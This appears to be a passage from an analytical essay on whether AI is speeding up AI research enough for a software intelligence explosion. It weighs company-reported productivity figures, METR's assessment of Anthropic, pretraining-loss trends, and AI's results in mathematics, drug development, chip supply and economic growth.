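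### Retraining old models

Other experiments examine the algorithms themselves. Earlier estimates implied that algorithms for training AI became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations were responsible by training small models with and without particular ones and comparing how much computing power each version needed to perform equally well. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

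They then repeated some of the training runs at several sizes. Most innovations helped by about the same factor at every size. The important exception was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design kept growing as the training runs got larger. This change accounted for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

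Suppose a new design needs half as much computing power as the old one in a small run, and its advantage doubles each time the run becomes ten times as large. In a run 100,000 times as large, it needs one sixty-fourth as much. A laboratory that now trains at that scale and compares the two designs there will measure a 64-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, up from 2-fold in the small run. The 32-fold increase comes from the larger run, because the design has not changed.

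With a fixed stock of chips, gains of this kind would largely stop once a laboratory had made its training runs as large as it could. The remaining gains, which are the same at every scale, could be small. Tadepalli uses a doubling time of 96 months for them, and at that rate algorithms would have become only about 2.6 times as efficient in those 11 years.

This is one of the better reasons to doubt a software intelligence explosion, but it does not rule one out. A laboratory that stopped adding chips today would already be working at enormous scale. If its researchers then found another design whose advantage grows with scale, they would get nearly all of the benefit at once. But the record up to 2023 contains only one innovation as important as the transformer, so nobody can estimate how many more a much larger research workforce would find. The experiments also do not cover the training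 methods behind the reasoning models that came later.

Researchers might be able to find such a design without huge experiments, by training candidates at several small sizes and checking whether their advantage grows with size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but that such runs may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

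### Experiments that could settle more

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found estimates of r for AI software that are mostly above 1 before any correction for compute, but they think their data are too weak to settle the question. They argue that new experiments would now help more than further analysis of the same data.

One proposed experiment would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and measure how much each researcher improves an algorithm. Laboratories normally give the most compute to the people and projects they consider most promising, so comparing existing projects cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better researchers or ideas. If researchers with small budgets did almost as well as those with large ones, compute would be a weak constraint. If progress fell nearly in proportion to the budget, a fixed stock of chips would hold back even a very large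 AI workforce.

Varying the size of the research team as well would help measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. The table shows how much research effort increases with ten times the compute, calculated using Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights, as in the earlier examples.

| σ | With the original team | With a team ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 5.5 times |
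| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 2.3 times |

If extra compute helped large teams more than small ones, σ would be below 1 and compute would be a bottleneck. If it helped large teams less, researchers could replace compute fairly easily. AI agents should make the experiment cheaper, since a laboratory can run ten or a thousand copies on the same problem without hiring anyone. The laboratory would have to count the compute that runs the agents separately from the compute they use for experiments.

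Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can learn most of what they need from small experiments. A third proposal is to measure how much progress comes from better data, for example by training an old algorithm on new data and a new algorithm on old data. If data explained most of the gain, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely.

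Gundlach and colleagues have done part of the second experiment, for innovations up to 2023 and at modest sizes. No laboratory seems to have published a randomised trial of compute budgets. METR's pilot has the closest method, but METR randomised the AI model rather than the number of chips. Chan and colleagues still describe the evidence on compute as mixed and call for more data.

Cost explains some of the delay. Checking whether an algorithm works at the largest scale takes a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford, and those companies have little reason to publish the results. A trial that varies researchers' compute budgets on small models would be far cheaper, and a university or an independent institute could run one now. It would show how well researchers cope with a shortage of chips at that scale, but a laboratory would still have to test whether the result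 holds for its leading models.

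## What AI companies report about their own research speed

The companies that could run such trials have mostly published records of how their own staff use AI. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, and OpenAI published *Research acceleration* in September 2026. Anthropic added more figures that month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's finding on how much research and development (R&D) its AI finishes with only high-level supervision. Decrypt reported Google DeepMind's figures in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

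| Company | What it counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of lines merged into its code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
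| OpenAI | Agents' running time for each day of human research work | Under 1 day, before June 2026 | 3.1 days, mid-August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Share of code changes that needed a human to steer or contribute | – | About 88%, October 2026 |

Anthropic's 80 per cent figure covers only code that went into production. Its leaders have given figures of 90 per cent or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The 26 per cent figure is more informative because it measures finished work instead of lines of code, although it depends on how Anthropic weighs small jobs against large ones and what it counts as "high-level" supervision.

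OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days measures effort rather than results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a mistaken approach adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours fixing a serious bug. In the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI also found that high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of its agents' output.

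### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time, and AI makes it ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 64, with 60 hours of other work and 4 hours of coding. The researcher finishes about 1.6 times as fast, even if AI writes every line. If coding took no time, the project would still take 60 hours, so the speed-up could not exceed about 1.67 times.

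Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it. Like the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, the company now produces code faster than its engineers can review it.

The eightfold rise in lines of code is also hard to interpret. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) suggests that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function, and that much of the code may be code nobody would have bothered to write by hand, worth 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code. If AI code is twice as long, eight times as many lines provide only four times as much functionality. If three quarters of that functionality is worth a tenth as much as the rest, the total value has risen by just 30 per cent. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed for similar reasons that engineers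 might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code.

Some of the extra work is still useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes did not save four years of human labor.

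In March, Anthropic also asked 130 research employees how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and METR (2026) observes that surveys have tended to find larger gains than field experiments. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

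### The work that people still do

The larger gains therefore depend on the other 60 hours, which include choosing experiments and deciding what the results mean. AI is already very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same program for training a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup depends on how much waste the original program contained and does not carry over to real training runs.

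The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to what the researcher did in 64 per cent of cases. For Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, the figure was 51 per cent.

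In all of these moments, the person had chosen badly. In a second set of 127 moments, when the person's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The first test is good evidence that AI's judgement is improving, but the second suggests it was still well short of a good researcher's.

Anthropic argues that this may not matter much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems right for most working days. But in the example above, even if AI also did half of the remaining 60 hours of work ten times as fast, the other 30 hours would limit the overall speed-up to about 3.3 times.

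### From faster staff to faster progress

Faster researchers still need computing power for their experiments, so AI progress should speed up less than they do. Estimates of how much less vary widely. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it said that doubling the pace of progress would take a staff speed-up about ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40-fold if it observed a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this and guesses that a 5-fold staff speed-up would double the pace. METR's July note guesses 3.5-fold.

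Each guess implies a weight on labour in the Cobb–Douglas version of Whitfill and Wu's formula, where σ is 1. The last column shows the effect of a genuine fourfold gain, calculated with that weight.

| Source | Staff speed-up needed to double the pace of progress | Implied weight on labour | Pace of progress if staff work 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's July note | 3.5 times | 0.55 | 2.2 times |
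| Redwood Research | 5 times | 0.43 | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times |

Anthropic's conversion fits poorly with what it reported a few months later. In a public report in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Under the conversion, that would require staff to have become nearly 40 times as fast, which is hard to believe, so the conversion probably gave too little weight to labour.

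In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

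Both statements could be true. Kavukcuoglu may have had newer models in mind. Or AI may be doing a large share of the work while ideas get harder to find, so that progress has stayed steady but would have slowed without AI. The October figures are still better evidence, because "a major factor" is not a measurement.

### An outside look at Anthropic

The most careful estimate for any company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on unreleased models, headcount and computing power. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year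 and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in relative speed, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

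If that is right, software progress must have become more than 1.9 times as fast, because capability scores rise with larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If each contributed half of the old pace, and the contribution from larger runs stayed the same, software progress would have had to become 2.8 times as fast to make the total 1.9 times as fast.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time gain from training models to reason at length that OpenAI did, only later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies started this kind of training. That earlier acceleration happened mainly at OpenAI and was about the same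 size as Anthropic's.

This fits several of the facts. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. But METR also judges that AI caused most of the current acceleration, partly based on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish. Anthropic's pace of progress over the next year should help show which explanation is right. It should stay at its new, faster level if the cause was a new training method, and keep rising as the models improve if the cause was AI's help with research.

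Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. He argues that a doubling from extra research labour rules out the most severe compute bottlenecks, although milder ones could still appear later. However, Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed, so its record cannot show how far extra labour would go without more chips.

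METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But OpenAI's report suggests that chips may already be scarce. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement-learning work on models of that class fell by 59 per cent. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity almost at once, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

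### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code.

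According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the correct next token was 37 per cent for GPT-3.5, 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 47 per cent for the model at 0.76. Small differences in loss can evidently accompany very large differences in ability.

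*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A steady increase in computing power would normally make the fall slow down rather than speed up, because each addition reduces loss by less than the last.

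### Rival explanations for the fall

AI's help with research could have caused the change, but the comparison also starts from a very slow period. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models still improved greatly in those years, mostly through later stages of training.

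gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had simply failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could use two years of accumulated human research at once, along with computing power that had been waiting for a large enough training run. In support, gw cites a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model from about March 2026 brought together two years of research.

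This could produce a sharp bend even if research didn't accelerate. Suppose each year researchers find ideas that would lower loss by 0.05, but the company can't use any of them for the first two years. Over the next six months, it applies all of those ideas plus the new ones found in that time. Measured loss stays flat for two years and then falls by 0.125 in six months, which is five times the rate at which researchers found the improvements.

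A single algorithmic advance or much larger training runs could also have caused a sudden drop. Distinguishing these causes requires knowing how much computing power went into each model, as well as its loss. Part of the change may come from the measurement itself. The sample of code is small, OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

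The backlog probably best explains why the bend is so sharp, because it accounts for the flat years as well as the fall. It would leave less for AI to explain, but AI could still have contributed, particularly to the later 2026 models. If the backlog explanation is right, the fall should slow down once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

Better algorithms seem to matter more than larger training runs at Anthropic. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable in the world, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest models could have used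 more, since this is true only of "most" models. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the finding does not show that a laboratory could do without more chips.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan mainly criticizes the measure for ignoring reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write working programs. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

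Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much AI progress does not show up as lower loss. At the same loss, reasoning models that anyone can download still improved about half as fast as the best such models did overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

Conversely, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026, but two indexes of capability did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Whatever the explanation, a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean that AI progress accelerated sevenfold.

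### How strong the feedback would have to be

Even if AI caused most of the recent acceleration, its effect on research may still be too weak to keep the acceleration going. In July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI raises research productivity by about 9 per cent for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than the 15 per cent needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

One way to read the threshold is that each point takes 15 per cent more research than the one before. After ten points, research would be 2.4 times as productive, but the next point would take 4 times as much research as the first. With the same staff and chips, progress would slow to about 60 per cent of its original pace. If each point raised productivity by 18 per cent, progress after ten points would be 1.3 times as fast as at the start.

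This is compatible with a doubling at Anthropic, because the companies are also adding people and chips. AI could speed up research as long as those inputs keep growing, but progress could still slow if they stopped growing. Reports of faster progress at a growing company are therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up research, but much weaker evidence for a software intelligence explosion.

The 9 per cent figure may already be out of date, since Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. In a note about *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, two of its authors call their calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain step is how much a rise in capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress.

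### What the companies would need to publish

The same note says that the companies have released a lot of useful data in the past six months, but could release much more. Chan and colleagues want to know how each company divides its research budget between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Those figures would help settle the weight on labour, which could currently be 0.19 or 0.55. Chan and colleagues also ask what share of research contributions AI makes and how quickly algorithms become more efficient.

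How a company measures that efficiency matters because some innovations help more in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found. A company that compares today's methods with very old ones will count the benefit of larger runs as algorithmic progress, while one that compares methods every few months, at nearly the same scale, will count very little of that benefit. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that companies make the more frequent comparisons, in which case their internal figures would barely exaggerate the case for an explosion. He asks them to publish the data so that others can check.

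AI companies have competitive reasons to withhold details about their research speed. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss record gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's published conclusions.

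The companies also have an interest in how people read the figures they do release, since a large speed-up may impress investors and recruits, while a small one may reassure regulators. OpenAI, for example, had announced a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it said in its September report that it had succeeded by its own measurements.

Anthropic had a reason to prefer a low number, because its safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold in July. According to Brinsa, METR also used the private version of the August report to calculate a 1.97-times speed-up from one of the company's main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative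 than "less than two".

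## Results in science and in the wider economy so far

Outside the AI companies, results differ greatly by field. Amodei's list of limiting factors suggests that AI should help most where a computer can check the answer, and least where people have to wait for cells, patients, regulators or builders. Results as of the end of 2026 mostly fit this.

### Mathematics and software

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

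Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two sums formed from a square grid of numbers. One, the determinant, can be calculated quickly even for a large grid by using shortcuts. The other, the permanent, looks almost identical, but AI has proved that it has no comparable shortcut.

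These results are strong evidence that returns to intelligence are high in mathematics. Excellent mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for generations, so a few more years of the same effort would probably not have settled it. AI also got better at mathematics very quickly. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026, up from about 5 per cent in July 2025.

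Mathematics suits AI unusually well because an AI system can attempt a proof, check each step with the proof assistant Lean, and try again, without a laboratory or anyone's permission. People mainly have to check that the theorem as written in Lean means the same as the original conjecture.

Progress is uneven even in mathematics. P versus NP, a more famous relative of VP versus VNP, is still open. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes AI-assisted searches for elliptic curves of high rank, a measure of how rich a curve's rational solutions are. The searches raised the record rank only from 29 to 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The new proofs also won't necessarily speed up technology. VP ≠ VNP establishes that a calculation cannot be done quickly, which does not lead directly to a better product.

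Computer-checked proofs about software have more immediate uses. In October, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

The comparison somewhat overstates what AI has achieved, because Claude's proofs cover narrower properties than the seL4 team's. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires. Claude has proved, for example, that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. But few software projects could ever have paid for even a narrow proof by hand, so AI has made such proofs practical.

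### Weather and proteins

Weather forecasters cannot run experiments on hurricanes, but they have decades of data and learn within days whether a forecast was right. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's newest hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The extra day matters a great deal to people who may have to evacuate. A one-day gain also fits Amodei's expectation that AI will predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead.

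Designing proteins requires experiments. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, with some help from specialised ones. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, and researchers could only identify these by making and testing the proteins.

At that success rate, a laboratory has to test 26 designs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds, if the designs succeed or fail independently. If better AI raised the rate to 50 per cent, five would be enough. This would save money and material but little time, because a laboratory can test all 26 designs in one batch.

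Good designs can still replace many experiments. Santoro (2026) notes that Absci can now find a working antibody by testing fewer than a hundred candidates, whereas the older approach screened physical libraries of millions of compounds. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this kind of substitution in AI research, but we can infer little from antibodies about how large the effect would be there.

### Faster discovery of drugs

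Finding a protein that binds its target is an early step in developing a drug. Chemists then have to turn promising molecules into a candidate safe enough to try in people, and several drug companies say AI has sped up this stage. *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, includes figures for Novartis, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi. Santoro gives figures for Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI.

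| Company | Work | Before, or usually | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis | Project start to drug candidate | 3 years | 18 months to 2 years |
| Novo Nordisk | Cycles of designing, making and testing molecules | About 8 cycles of 8 weeks | 3 cycles of 4 weeks |
| Insilico Medicine | Choice of target to drug candidate | 4 to 6 years | About 18 months |
| Sanofi | An asthma treatment | – | At least a year saved |

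Novo Nordisk's figures are the most striking, with 64 weeks of work cut to 12. All these figures come from the companies themselves, which chose what to report. But several rivals all report time savings, so it seems likely that AI has at least halved the time for some early work.

Speeding up the early work on a drug has a smaller effect on total development time. Suppose a drug needs five years of early work, seven years of human testing and one year of review. Cutting the early work to 18 months shortens the total from 13 years to nine and a half. Even if the early work took no time, the total would be eight years.

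### Human trials

Human testing has three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a few dozen people, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares it with the alternative in as many as 3,000. According to the US regulator's figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), Phase 2 can last two years and Phase 3 up to four.

There is little evidence that AI has shortened clinical development. *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), a review of clinical failures, finds that trials still take about as long as they did with conventional methods. As an exception, Sanofi saved a year on its asthma treatment by skipping a study to select the dose. Companies also report that AI drafts regulatory documents much faster. Merck, for example, says the time for a fully reviewed first draft fell from 180 hours to 80. But *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (2026)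 notes that nobody has independently replicated such figures. It also cites an average of 83 days from the end of data collection to an approved report, so even writing the report instantly would save less than three months.

Insilico's rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, has spent about three times as long in human trials as in discovery, and its largest trial has only just begun. The drug entered Phase 1 in 2021, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery: from algorithmic foundations to clinical translation* (2026). Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in its Phase 3 trial in September 2026.

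AI could also help by making trials succeed more often. Santoro cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered drugs. Between 80 and 90 per cent passed Phase 1, compared with about half of drugs historically. About 40 per cent passed Phase 2, which is the usual rate. If Phase 3 results are also typical, the chance that a drug entering trials reaches the market would rise from 5–10 per cent to 9–18 per cent.

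*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) attributes the difference between the phases to what each one tests. Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule that AI has learned to predict, such as whether the body tolerates it. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, so even an excellent molecule will fail if it is aimed at the wrong protein.

Both success rates are uncertain. The sample is small, companies supplied much of the data, and they apply the label "AI-discovered" to drugs developed with very different amounts of AI, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns. The Phase 1 advantage might not come from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) reports an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases and chemistry, where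 safety problems are less likely.

No AI-discovered drug has full US approval yet. AIAIAI.FYI lists zasocitinib as the closest, with a decision due in early 2027. It may not count as AI-discovered, though, because its discoverers relied on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

### Amodei's predictions for biology

In 2024 Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he thought could come as early as 2026. If it did arrive in 2026, that period would end between 2031 and 2036, so the prediction has not failed yet.

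Amodei argued that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a benefit. In a standard trial, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients, for example 100 instead of 900. Amodei pointed out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thought a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish.

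MIT Technology Review argues that curing most diseases within a decade is impossible because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That is too strong, because seven years is typical of drugs with modest effects, and trials of more effective drugs can finish sooner. But the COVID trials finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the disease, whereas a trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's has to wait until untreated people start to decline, however well the drug works.

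Amodei's forecast requires AI to find drugs with much larger effects, which should lead to more successes in Phase 2 trials. That has not happened yet. However, the drugs in the Boston Consulting Group analysis came from specialised tools several years behind today's models, whereas Amodei was describing a "virtual biologist" that directs the whole research process and invents new methods of measurement. The Phase 2 record is therefore good evidence that designing molecules faster is not enough, but weak evidence against his forecast. A fair test needs Phase 2 results for drugs whose targets were chosen by recent models, and those results are still years away.

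AI might also raise the number of new drugs without speeding up the development of any single drug, since companies can run many trials at once. But supplying more candidates will not be enough. If the industry has the money and patients for 100 Phase 2 trials a year, and 40 per cent succeed, it gets 40 successes whether AI supplies 200 candidates or 2,000. If AI chose candidates well enough that 80 per cent succeeded, the same trials would yield 80. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares the present situation to sports cars queuing at a slow toll booth.

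The number of AI-enabled drug candidates in human trials has grown slowly so far. Ya Libnan reports that researchers counted 129 in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier, or growth of roughly 16 per cent a year.

### New limits on papers, chips and power

A similar queue has formed at arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before publication. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators saw more papers with little substance. From 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. AI has made papers much easier to write, but somebody still has to decide which ones deserve attention.

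Mathematics partly avoids this problem because Lean can check a proof that nobody has read. But people cannot learn much from the original Riemann proof, which has 17 million lines. A version that appeared five days later has only 76,000, so AI may help with understanding as well.

Physical shortages are harder to relieve. Supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the world's memory-chip capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, cited in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29 per cent in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14 per cent.

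Data centres also need electricity, and people who live nearby may object. In the November 2026 elections, candidates of both US parties campaigned on electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. Better algorithms can reduce the power needed for a given task, but total demand may still rise if companies respond by running more AI.

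### How fast chip supply could grow

AI could raise the supply of chips quickly at first. If AI companies, which already buy half of memory production, outbid everyone else for the rest, their supply would double. If AI also helped a factory raise the share of its chips that work from 80 per cent to 100 per cent, its output of working chips would rise by a quarter. Together these gains would multiply supply by 2.5. But each can happen only once, and laboratories' spending on compute has recently grown 3.7-fold a year. If demand for chips kept growing at that rate, it would use up the gains in about eight months.

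Further growth would have to come from better chip designs and new factories. Bloom and colleagues' history of the chip industry suggests that AI researchers could keep finding better designs for a long time. Adding factories would be slower. Even if AI cut the time to build and equip a factory from, say, three years to 18 months, software that doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months would become 16 times as efficient before the factory made its first chip.

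Capable robots might speed up construction further. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts with 96 per cent success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines. But a robot that succeeds 96 per cent of the time at each step completes a 20-step job without an error only 44 per cent of the time. Building a chip factory takes far more than 20 steps, and many of them are less repetitive than packing parts.

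These delays would slow a hardware-driven explosion for the first few years but would not prevent one, because a company can use new factories, robots and power stations to build more of them.

### Nordhaus's tests

If AI were about to make the whole economy grow explosively, economists should see signs of it in ordinary statistics. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed a set of tests. He derived them from a simple model, with growth of 20 per cent a year as the threshold for a singularity:

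1. The economy produces output from labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. Information capital gets better at a constant rate h.
2. If σ between the two is above 1, firms keep shifting towards information capital, and its share of income approaches 100 per cent.
3. Output then depends almost entirely on information capital, and the economy reinvests a share s of that output in more of it. The growth rate approaches h + s × (output ÷ capital).
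4. Because information capital keeps improving, output per unit of capital keeps rising, and so does the growth rate.

Suppose output per dollar of capital rises 10 per cent a year, 20 per cent of output is invested, and each dollar of capital initially produces 50 cents of output a year. Output then grows at 20 per cent a year. After seven years each dollar of capital produces about twice as much, so output grows at 30 per cent a year, and after 14 years it grows at 50 per cent. But if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck.

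The table compares Nordhaus's results with newer US figures where available. The newer figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) and Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026).

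| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result in 2017 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth rising | Negative | Output per hour up 2.1% in a year |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive | Pay and benefits down to 49.6% of national income |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Negative | – |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Positive | AI construction lifting business investment |
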